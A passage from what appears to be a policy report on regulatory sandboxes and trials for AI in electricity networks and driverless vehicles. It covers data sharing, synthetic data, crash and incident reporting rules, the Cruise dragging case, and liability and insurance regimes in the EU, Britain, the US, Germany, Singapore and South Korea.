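Customers have no similar right to demand the network company's own records. Ofgem comes closest to requiring their release. Its guidance treats energy system data as open unless a check finds a reason to restrict it, such as privacy, security or commercial harm. The start-up may therefore find load data for larger substations online, but the exceptions cover much of what it needs most, including the detailed records of small transformers.

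### Ofgem's data terms

Respondents to Ofgem's consultation on its technical sandbox consistently named data availability as a key constraint on testing. In response, Ofgem decided that the sandbox would support representative, anonymised and synthetic datasets, but it did not order companies to share data. Participants may also use operational data where appropriate, if they meet legal and security requirements. They must use no more data than the test needs, control who can see it, and manage it from the time they receive it until they delete it.

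Anonymised data is real data that nobody can trace to a person. Companies often produce it by combining data from several households, which can remove detail that a test needs. For example, the average demand of fifty homes doesn't show when three neighbours on the same cable switch on their heat pumps together. Representative data only has to resemble the conditions in which the software will work, so it may be real or artificial.

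Ofgem doesn't prescribe data sources. Respondents asked how a lead company and its technology partner should divide responsibility for data, and Ofgem left this to its forthcoming guidance. The division matters because the partner may have trained the model on data the lead company has never seen.

Ofgem has not specified who will produce the synthetic datasets. If each project makes its own, the results will be hard to compare, and companies with good records can make better data than newcomers. A shared dataset built from several network companies' records would reduce both problems, but those companies would first have to agree to contribute.

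### What synthetic data can and cannot test

Developers produce synthetic data in two main ways. They can write a simulation, for example of how people drive home and charge their cars, or they can train a statistical model on real records and use it to generate new ones with similar patterns.

Either method is good enough to test whether software runs properly, such as whether the start-up's program copes with missing readings, duplicate meters or a hundred times as many homes. Either can also create situations that real records rarely contain. A network company may have no record of a severe cold spell during a cable failure, but a simulation can produce a thousand versions of one. Respondents to Ofgem's consultation valued synthetic data partly for such rare cases. For driverless cars, a simulator can show a child running into the road as often as the test requires without putting anyone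 in danger.

Synthetic data is much weaker evidence of how accurate the software will be in practice, because it contains only the patterns its makers included or the generating model learned. Suppose 100 homes on one transformer each have a 7-kilowatt car charger with a 20% chance of running at any given moment in the evening. If the simulation treats the households as independent, on average 20 chargers run at once and draw 140 kilowatts. The standard deviation is 28 kilowatts, so the load rarely exceeds about 225 kilowatts.

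Real households can respond to the same events. If a cheap tariff starts at 11 p.m. and 80 chargers switch on together, the load is 560 kilowatts. A test that simulates each household independently will miss the overload that the software is supposed to predict, even if each household looks realistic. Adding the tariff to the simulation solves this problem, but synthetic data cannot reveal a cause that its makers didn't think of and that was absent from their source records.

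Simulated data is also poor evidence of how people will respond to the software. If a program repeatedly delays their heating, some households will override it or leave the trial, but in a simulation that number is only an assumption. Similarly, a camera system that recognises simulated pedestrians may still miss a real one against low winter sun.

Synthetic data does not automatically protect privacy either. The model that generates it can reproduce records it learned from, especially unusual ones, such as that of the only home in a village with a heated pool. This risk tends to rise as the data becomes more realistic. A cautious project would therefore check the synthetic records for near-copies of real ones before releasing them.

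A sensible compromise is to develop the software on synthetic data and then test it on a small set of real records not used in its development. If its errors are much larger on the real records, the synthetic data has left out something important. In an EU sandbox, the comparison could also help a company show that synthetic data is inadequate, as Article 59 requires before the company may use personal data.

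### What a data agreement must fix

Even when a holder is willing to share, the parties need a written agreement. It should cover at least the following terms.

| Term | What the parties should settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The tests for which the recipient may use the data | The recipient uses it to train an unrelated product |
| Roles | Who decides how to use personal data, answers customers and reports leaks | A customer complains and each company refers her to the other |
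| Access | Who may see the data, on whose computers, and who checks | Copies spread to contractors and cloud services |
| Retention | How long the recipient may keep each kind of record | Household data stays on a server for years |
| Deletion | What the recipient must erase, including backups, and how it proves this | A forgotten copy leaks after the trial |
| Trained models | Who may use, sell or retrain the model after the trial | A competitor buys a model that learned from the holder's records |

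For personal data, the GDPR partly determines each party's role. A controller decides why and how to use the data, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. A start-up that only runs tests for a network company can be a processor. If it also uses the data to improve a product it will sell to others, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. Calling the start-up a processor in the contract does not change this.

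Deleting data promptly protects households but makes the trial's results harder to check later. If a transformer burns out two years after the trial, an investigator may want to know why the software rated it safe, but the readings will be gone. The technical description that Article 59 requires would help somewhat. The parties can also agree to keep data that doesn't identify anyone, such as the temperature of a large transformer, for longer than household readings.

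Ownership of trained models is probably the hardest term to negotiate. Neither Article 59 nor the Data Act settles it, so it depends largely on the contract. The network company may feel that the model is built from years of its records, while the start-up needs to sell the product elsewhere to survive. One solution is for the start-up to keep the general model and the network company to keep the version adjusted to its records. The start-up then loses some of what it learned, but it can promise its next customer the same protection.

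Deleting the training data does not remove everything the model learned from it. A model's forecast for a transformer that serves one farmhouse may still reveal when that family is away. The parties should therefore agree on a test for such information before the model leaves the project, and decide who pays for retraining if the model fails.

A contract term that takes away a user's rights under the Data Act does not bind the user, and an unfair term on data access that one company imposes on another is not binding either. If a recipient, such as a start-up, misuses data obtained under the Act, the data holder can require it to erase the data and, in serious cases, to stop selling products or services based on it.

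The Commission published non-binding model terms on data access and use on 19 November 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. A small company can start from these terms instead of drafting its own. It should still compare them with its sandbox plan, because the plan limits how it may use the data even if the contract permits more.

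## What must participants report to regulators and the public?

A data agreement covers the records that go into a trial, but the trial also produces its own, such as operating logs, incident reports, test results and lessons. Driving trials have the strictest reporting rules because a fault can injure people outside the trial within seconds. Ofgem's pilot for energy AI cannot affect real customers, so its rules are mostly about publishing lessons.

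### Crash reports to the US government

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required named companies to report crashes since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, including prototypes, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

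For an automated driving system, the company has five calendar days to report a crash after learning that:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag opened
- a vehicle needed towing.

The company reports less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it reports damage only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The data therefore usually omit crashes in which another driver lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi.

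The deadline runs from the first allegation, which can be a customer complaint or a news article. NHTSA therefore gets the report while evidence is fresh, but many first reports will contain unconfirmed details. If a company learns that important details in a five-day report were wrong, it must correct them by the 15th of the following month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

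Until 2025 companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet that deadline, although the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. The agency now expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies and estimates that its changes to the reporting rules cut the annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

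#### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three entries: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. These entries are often the most useful for understanding why a crash happened, though NHTSA can reject a confidentiality claim.

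State governments get the same edited data as everyone else because federal law bars NHTSA from sharing the rest with them, according to the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA also wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If they did, a state deciding whether to allow a driverless service could have less information about that service's crashes than it has now.

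The federal crash data leaves out mileage. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first has four times as many crashes in the database, although it crashes one-fifth as often per mile. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety, and that it can request mileage during an investigation.

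Companies also do not have to report near misses, because the agency decided that requiring this would burden them too much. The Grab vehicle that braked and steered away from a girl in Punggol would not have met the federal definition of a crash, and neither would the Waymo cars that drove into a closed section of freeway in California.

No independent body verifies the reports. NHTSA does compare them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it investigates some crashes itself. Companies have made basic errors, such as classifying driver assistance as automated driving, according to NHTSA's crash data page. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported a three-year extension of the reporting order. In May 2026 NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a regulation.

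### California's permit reports

The California DMV can ask companies for more information because they need its permits. On 28 April 2026 it changed their reporting duties in an update that California State Assembly (2026) staff called the most significant to its driverless rules since 2018.

California's earlier rules required a company testing vehicles to report a collision within 10 days (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48*). The company also had to report "disengagements", the occasions when automated driving was switched off, even if the driver was only being cautious. As a result, a company that told its drivers to take over early looked worse than one that told them to wait.

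The California DMV said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The new rule no longer penalises companies for having cautious test drivers, but companies could disagree about what counts as a malfunction. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's speed, a company might describe the driver's intervention as ordinary caution.

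California DMV's other new measures leave less room for interpretation. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. The incident with the misjudged cyclist might at least be reported as hard braking.

These reports also affect whether a company can expand. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, most applicants for a deployment permit must first test for 50,000 miles in the conditions where they intend to operate. They must submit their mileage, the past year's federal collision reports, and records of hard braking. Developers of vehicles that need no human driver must also report immobilised vehicles, while developers of systems that can hand control back to a driver must report system failures instead.

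Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see an apparent traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices can bring dangerous driving to the DMV's attention even when there is no crash.

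### Logs in Germany, Singapore and Britain

Germany requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the operator, to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, software version, weather, the quality of the data connection and any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The keeper must store them when the technical supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle makes an unplanned evasive manoeuvre, when operations are disrupted, and after accidents and near-accidents. The US order omits near-accidents. The Federal Motor Transport Authority does not receive the German data automatically, but it can demand them and share non-personal parts with researchers.

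Singapore's 2017 rules require each test vehicle to carry a recorder that logs the time, location and speed, whether the vehicle was driving itself and when an operator took over. The company must also notify the Land Transport Authority of incidents. After the near miss in Punggol, the authority could describe publicly how the vehicle had detected the girl and reacted, which would have been difficult without detailed records.

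In Great Britain, holders of the new passenger permits must publish reports on their service, including what they do for older and disabled passengers and how they keep passengers safe. Permits can also set conditions on collecting and sharing data. The 2024 Act contains stronger powers for vehicles authorised as self-driving. Once that part of the scheme starts, investigators will be able to demand information from the companies responsible for these vehicles. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information will be a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

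| | What companies must provide | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | Crash reports | Five days for serious crashes, otherwise the 15th of the next month | NHTSA, and the public after redactions |
| California | Collision, braking, mileage and breakdown data, depending on the permit | With a deployment application and in reports under the permit, plus 72 hours to answer a police notice | DMV |
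| Germany | Stored vehicle data | When the authority asks | Federal Motor Transport Authority, with some data for researchers |
| Singapore | Incident notices and recorder data | After an incident | Land Transport Authority |
| Great Britain, passenger permits | Reports on the service, plus data required by the permit | As the permit specifies | The public for the reports, authorities for other data |

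### The Cruise case

Cruise reported its most serious crash promptly but left out the most important fact, that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car threw the woman into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. It moved forward about six metres, at up to seven miles per hour, with her trapped underneath. She was seriously injured.

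The next day Cruise staff met officials from the city, the DMV and NHTSA. More than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff did not mention the dragging because they planned to let officials see it in the full video, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

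The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to collisions, and its chief executive resigned in November.

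Three authorities later imposed penalties:

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding full information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

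Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that staff had meant to deceive them. Cruise nevertheless admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi service, which had not resumed driverless rides. The company cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only reason for the closure. Still, losing the permits did more damage than the penalties, which came to about $2.1 million.

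The current rules might not prevent another omission like Cruise's. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because companies usually contact it directly after notable crashes, but Cruise had done that too. A stricter deadline would not have helped, since Cruise filed its first report quickly.

A company would probably use the narrative to describe what a vehicle did after the impact, and it can ask to keep the narrative from the public. California's definition of a data recorder covers only the 30 seconds before a collision, so a recorder could meet this minimum without capturing the dragging. Recording until the vehicle comes to a final stop would close that gap. If there were a separate entry for movement after the impact, a company would have to either disclose such a manoeuvre or make a plainly false statement.

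### What Ofgem will publish

Participants in Ofgem's technical sandbox must document their project's design, how they tested it and what happened, including the system's behaviour, performance and risks. Ofgem also expects them to have incident response procedures and to keep records that make the system's behaviour traceable. It will publish only aggregated, non-confidential lessons.

The publication terms come mainly from Ofgem's January proposal. Participants keep the rights to their projects but must agree that Ofgem may publish non-confidential results, and they can review any publication before its release. Ofgem left the detailed terms to its later decision, the participation agreements and guidance. The June decision kept the general approach, so much of the detail depends on agreements that Ofgem has not yet published.

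Publication is supposed to keep competition fair. A participant gets free entry, the attention of Ofgem's staff and perhaps a computing environment that its competitors don't get. If a supplier used the sandbox to learn how to forecast heat-pump demand and kept the method private, public support would have helped it win customers from companies that Ofgem had turned away.

Competitors gain more from published lessons that are specific. "Test forecasts during cold spells" is easy to publish, but most engineers already know it. The finding that forecasts became unreliable below minus five degrees because the training data contained too few cold days would help them much more. It could also reveal a participant's weakness, even if the report didn't name the company, because few companies will take part in each round.

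The AI Reg Lab's published findings give some idea of what to expect. The Association of Meter Operators' *Ofgem AI Reg Lab* (2026) recommended the July findings to the metering sector as a useful framework for uses such as asset management and customer support. But the findings contain no measurements, so they would not help a competitor improve a product.

Ofgem could publish more without exposing trade secrets if it required every project to disclose its success criteria before the test and, afterwards, whether it met them. Competitors would learn which approaches had failed and could avoid repeating them. Disclosure might deter companies that expect to fail, and Ofgem would learn little from a pilot that attracts only safe projects.

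Ofgem must answer freedom of information requests, which also limits how far it can keep participants' information confidential. The Utilities Act 2000 restricts what it can disclose about individual businesses, and Ofgem has promised to work with participants and apply exemptions where appropriate. A participant with very sensitive information may still prefer to show it to Ofgem's staff without giving them a copy.

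### Exit reports in the EU

The EU AI Act gives companies more control over publication. The authority can publish a company's exit report only if the company expressly agrees. The European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, also need the company's consent to read it.

Companies will be more willing to publish favourable reports, so the published ones may make sandbox projects look more successful than they are. Authorities partly correct for this by publishing annual reports, or summaries of them, on the results, incidents and lessons of their sandboxes. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so many countries will publish none before 2028.

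Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has been more open, publishing exit reports that name the participants. One, from 2020, covers Heathrow Airport's plan to use facial recognition to move passengers through its terminals. Another airport could learn from the legal questions Heathrow faced, which an anonymous summary might have left out.

The AI Act is stricter about serious incidents in real-world tests outside a sandbox. The company must tell the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident causes a "serious and irreversible disruption" to critical infrastructure.

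The word "irreversible" could exclude many electricity failures from the two-day deadline. If charging software cuts power to a district for three hours, the network company can restore the supply, so the deadline may not apply. The company would still have to report within the longer deadlines if the power cut seriously harmed someone's health or property. A sandbox plan can avoid the uncertainty by requiring participants to report any power cut within a day.

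### Disclosure and candour

Companies have reasons to tell regulators less when they expect their reports to be published. If an engineer writes that the software misclassified a collision, an injured person's lawyer may use the statement as evidence, and competitors can use it in their marketing. Company lawyers will therefore tend to prefer short, neutral reports, which are technically correct but do not help regulators find the fault.

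Secrecy also stops researchers from checking a regulator's conclusions, lets other companies repeat the same mistakes, and leaves residents having to trust officials who may be keen for a trial to succeed. In the Cruise case, the company could have told regulators privately about the dragging, so a promise of secrecy would not necessarily have made its staff more forthcoming.

Aviation deals with the problem by protecting people who report mistakes. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within 10 days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Protecting reporters encourages them to report near misses, which nobody else may have noticed.

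Trials of driverless vehicles could adopt aviation's protection from penalties more easily than its anonymity. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but in a town with one or two driverless services, readers could guess which company a report was about. Britain's 2024 Act also follows aviation in providing for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to find the causes, without assigning blame.

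A sensible compromise would separate facts from explanations. The company would publish the time and place of each incident, any injuries, the vehicle's movements before and after the impact, and the fleet's mileage. It could give the regulator its analysis of the cause in confidence, and the regulator would agree not to fine the company on the basis of an honest analysis. This protection would end if the company concealed or falsified a material fact.

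The public would still rely on the regulator's interpretation of the confidential part. An independent expert with access to the full file could check that interpretation and publish a conclusion without the trade secrets. California already allows for outside experts when the DMV reviews the safety evidence in a deployment application, so doing the same for serious incidents would be a modest step.

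## Who is responsible if a trial breaks a rule or causes harm?

Sandbox rules mostly affect whether a company is punished. Compensation comes largely from general law, though a trial's terms can add safeguards such as compulsory insurance. An injured person can therefore sue a company even if the regulator has promised not to fine it for an honest incident report. A company that keeps to every condition of its permit can still owe damages if its vehicle hits someone. It can also lose its permission without having hurt anybody, as Waymo did on California's freeways.

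### Fines in an EU sandbox

The amended Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, keeps sandbox participants liable under EU and national law for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. It also bars authorities from fining participants for breaches of the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Outside a sandbox, a company that breaches the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

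The protection from fines depends on following the plan. If a plan allows a start-up's charging algorithm to control 2,000 cars and the start-up adds 500 more without asking, it loses the protection even if the extra cars cause no trouble. If it keeps to the plan and the authority's guidance turns out to be wrong, the authority cannot fine it, but a household that suffered damage can still claim. The authority can also suspend the test, and the article does not rule out criminal prosecution.

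A grid trial can break energy and data-protection law as well as the AI Act. Article 57(12) rules out fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance. A company should therefore involve the data-protection authority from the start, since GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover. In the first sandboxes, protection from GDPR fines may matter more than protection from AI Act fines. The high-risk duties for grid and traffic software do not apply until December 2027, and most of them concern systems already on the market or in service, so a sandbox participant has few of them to breach.

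The condition in the article refers to "prospective providers", the companies developing a system. A network company that only uses a start-up's software during the trial cannot be sure of the same protection from fines, although the Act places duties on users too. Companies that test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox are just as liable for damage as those inside one and have no such protection, which is one reason to accept the sandbox's longer admission process.

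Even this limited protection has critics. Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that fines deter unsafe practices before they cause harm, so suspending them may leave a gap in accountability during the experiment. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, part of its work on AI accountability, the US telecommunications agency NTIA reports that some commenters doubted whether AI developers should have a safe harbour for harm their systems cause. That concern largely doesn't apply to Article 57(12), which leaves victims' claims intact. Tran's objection is stronger, but the authority can still stop a test, which can hurt a start-up with one product more than a fine would.

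### What Ofgem does not promise

Under Ofgem's January 2026 proposal for an AI technical sandbox, Ofgem could still take enforcement action against participants. They would not have to follow the feedback they receive, but they would remain responsible for complying with the rules. The feedback would not be legal advice or a statement of Ofgem's position, and Ofgem could reach a different view later.

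Ofgem does not repeat the sentence on enforcement in its June decision, but it states that taking part does not imply that a system complies with the rules or is suitable for deployment. The participation agreements will contain the detailed terms.

An EU participant therefore gets something in return for following the authority's guidance, while a British energy company does not. The difference matters less than it may seem, because Ofgem's sandbox keeps tests away from customers and live equipment, so a test is very unlikely to cause a power cut. If Ofgem made a promise that covered the later launch, it would also in effect be approving a product it had seen only under test conditions.

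A company may worry more about what a test reveals than about the test itself. Suppose a supplier tests a new version of the software it already uses to spot customers in financial difficulty, and the test shows that both versions overlook people on prepayment meters. Ofgem would then know of a possible licence breach in the supplier's live business. Fear of enforcement may therefore keep some companies out of the sandbox. Ofgem could promise not to penalise problems that participants disclose and promptly fix, while keeping its powers over any they hide.

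The lead participant is responsible for the whole project, so Ofgem will hold the energy company leading it responsible if a partner start-up mishandles data. The company needs a contract with the start-up to recover any cost. Neither the proposal nor the decision settles who compensates a household whose meter readings leak from the test environment, although respondents had raised data leaks as a risk in 2025. The household would have to rely on data-protection law, which gives people a claim against organisations that mishandle their data.

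### Offences when software drives

Traffic law mostly punishes drivers, so a country that allows vehicles to drive themselves has to decide whom to prosecute when one runs a red light. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to control the vehicle while an authorised system drives it. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

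The immunity generally ends when the vehicle has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person walks away from the vehicle. It also does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment to use the system where it is not authorised.

In other respects the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, so they can be prosecuted for being drunk. Anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, usually with the vehicle's logs. The immunity continues if the government withdraws a system's authorisation and the person could not reasonably have known.

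None of this applies yet. The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), gives late 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions of the Act. In current trials with a safety driver, the driver or operator is responsible for the vehicle like any other driver, according to *Automated passenger service permits*.

London's first robotaxi service uses cars with technology from the British company Wayve and carries Uber customers under an ordinary private hire licence, so the law requires a human driver. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the new permit route for driverless services was still unused in September.

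A safety driver can therefore be prosecuted for a software error. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her almost six seconds before impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had designed the software and chosen to rely on one person to watch it for hours with little to do.

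In British pilots without a safety driver, passengers have no responsibility for how the vehicle behaves. The permit holder and its partners must update the software, maintain the vehicles and respond to problems. From late 2027 the 2024 Act will divide these duties between the company behind the driving system, which will have to ensure that the system still meets the standard for self-driving, and a licensed operator, which will deal with problems during journeys.

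The government has fewer ways to punish a permit holder until section 84, on civil sanctions for breaking the permit scheme, takes effect. It left that section out of the provisions that took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Officials can change, suspend or withdraw a permit or the special order that exempts a vehicle from construction and use rules. A breach may also damage the company's repute in later applications, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). A service that leaves its permitted area also loses its exemption from taxi and bus law.

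### Who pays after a road accident

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that operates it, is liable under the Road Traffic Act. The keeper must pay compensation if the vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property, without proof that anybody was careless. The main exception is an event beyond anyone's control. Lawmakers adapted the rule for driverless vehicles in 2021. It normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but not driverless shuttles.

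When an automated system was driving, the Act caps strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit. A victim with larger losses must prove fault to recover the rest. The keeper's insurance must also cover the remote technical supervisor. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they do not need to know whether the software, the supervisor or a worn brake caused the accident.

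In Britain, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage, including the insured person. Some public bodies don't need motor insurance, and in those cases the vehicle's owner pays. These rules are in section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which has applied since April 2021.

The rule also applies if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. In Britain, the pedestrian in the Cruise case could therefore have claimed from the robotaxi's insurer, even though a different car had hit her first.

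The insurer does not pay for damage to the vehicle or to goods the vehicle carries for payment. Property claims from one accident are subject to the limit for compulsory motor insurance, currently £1.2 million. The insurer can pay less to a victim who was partly to blame, including the person in charge of the vehicle, as Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains. After paying, it can claim against anyone else who was liable, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*. It might pursue the software developer under product liability law.

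The British rule covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Pilots without a safety driver need this listing, and the Department for Transport requires an insurance policy that covers all liabilities from the vehicle and its operation for the pilot's specific use and duration. The rule doesn't cover trials in which a safety driver remains responsible.

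As a result, a person hit by a less mature vehicle may have the weaker claim. Suppose a test car with a safety driver swerves into a cyclist too suddenly for even a careful driver to prevent it. The cyclist cannot show that the driver was careless, so she has to prove a fault in the company's testing or a defect in the vehicle. If the same car were driving itself in a pilot, its insurer would have to pay. The company could close this gap by agreeing in the trial's terms to compensate victims of test vehicles as though the vehicles were on the list.

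Singapore requires a company to hold liability insurance for the whole trial. A company that cannot get insurance must deposit at least S$1.5 million with the Land Transport Authority. These rules ensure that some money is available, but they don't determine who is liable, so a victim generally has to prove carelessness under ordinary law. California similarly requires $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that the company can insure itself.

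South Korea's 2019 sandbox laws require participants to have liability insurance and reverse the burden of proof. A participant whose product harms a user must pay unless it proves that it acted without intent or negligence. This helps victims who have no access to the company's code or test records, although a company that took proper care and kept good records can still avoid paying. Accidents involving driverless cars come under motor insurance law. The insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

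| | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper, through its insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the harm | Cap on strict liability |
| Britain, listed vehicle driving itself | Insurer | That the vehicle at least partly caused the accident | Excludes vehicles not yet on the list |
| Britain, trial with a safety driver | Whoever was at fault, usually through the motor insurer | Carelessness or a defect | Hard to prove if the driver had no time to react |
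| Singapore | Whoever is liable, backed by insurance or a deposit | Usually carelessness | Losses can exceed the deposit |
| South Korea, general sandbox | Participant, through its insurer | That the product caused the harm | A careful company can avoid paying |

The German and British rules are clearly better for victims than Singapore's. They make an operator or its insurer pay first, even for a developer's mistake, which is the usual objection to them. But those companies know who the developer is, can negotiate a contract with it and can afford engineers to examine the logs, while a pedestrian can do none of this.

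Another drawback of compulsory insurance is that insurers have little data for pricing the risk, so they may charge a start-up more than it can afford or refuse to cover it. A refusal can be useful if the insurer has found a weakness in the safety case, but it may only reflect the lack of data. Singapore's deposit still allows a trial in these cases, but a company's ability to pay it does not show that its vehicles are safe.

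### When the software itself is defective

An insurer that has paid a victim will often want to recover the money from the software's developer. A victim with no insurer to claim from may have to sue the developer directly. Both can use product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. The EU's 1985 directive left unclear whether software by itself was a product.

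The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, removes that doubt by counting software as a product, whether it runs inside a car or on a remote server. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to change their national laws. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

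Software can also become defective after the sale. Under the new rules, as long as a developer controls the product, it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce and for missing security updates. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.

Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover income that a business loses because of a power failure.

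It is less clear whether the directive covers test versions. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A prototype on a closed track would fit this exception. A robotaxi that carries the public probably would not. "Putting into service" includes a product's first use in a commercial activity, even if nobody pays, and a public trial meant to build a business probably counts as one.

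In 2001, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the old directive's term "put into circulation" broadly. A Danish hospital group had made its own fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defect in the fluid made a kidney unusable. The court held that the fluid had been put into circulation although nobody had sold it.

A developer could argue that the AI Act describes sandboxes as places to test systems *before* they reach the market or enter service. If a court applied that description to the directive, developers could avoid strict liability by joining a sandbox. That result would be hard to reconcile with Article 57(12), which preserves liability to third parties, but the article refers to existing liability law and creates no new claim. Until courts settle the question, a sandbox authority could ask participants to accept liability as if their products were already on the market.

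Great Britain still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old EU directive, so it remains doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as a product there. An insurer trying to recover money from a developer will have an easier case if the software was supplied as part of a car.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have required companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, shifted the burden of proof to them. The Commission abandoned it in February 2025 after widespread criticism of its limited scope, according to Tran. That decision makes little difference to a pedestrian in Germany, who doesn't need to prove fault, but it matters more to a bakery that loses a day's sales because a charging algorithm cut off its power. The Product Liability Directive does not cover lost sales alone, so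 the bakery depends on its country's fault rules and how they treat power cuts.

### Why grid failures are harder to compensate

A road accident usually involves a few vehicles, each with an insurer, whereas a grid failure can affect thousands of people at once, and several companies may have contributed to it. Suppose an algorithm starts charging 3,000 cars at the same time and a substation disconnects. The developer may blame the supplier's price signal, the supplier the network company's protection settings, and the network company the algorithm, and all three may be partly right.

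The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 showed how disputes over responsibility develop, although AI was not the issue. Spain's government blamed both the grid operator's planning and power plants that had failed to control voltage as required. The operator and the plants' owners blamed each other.

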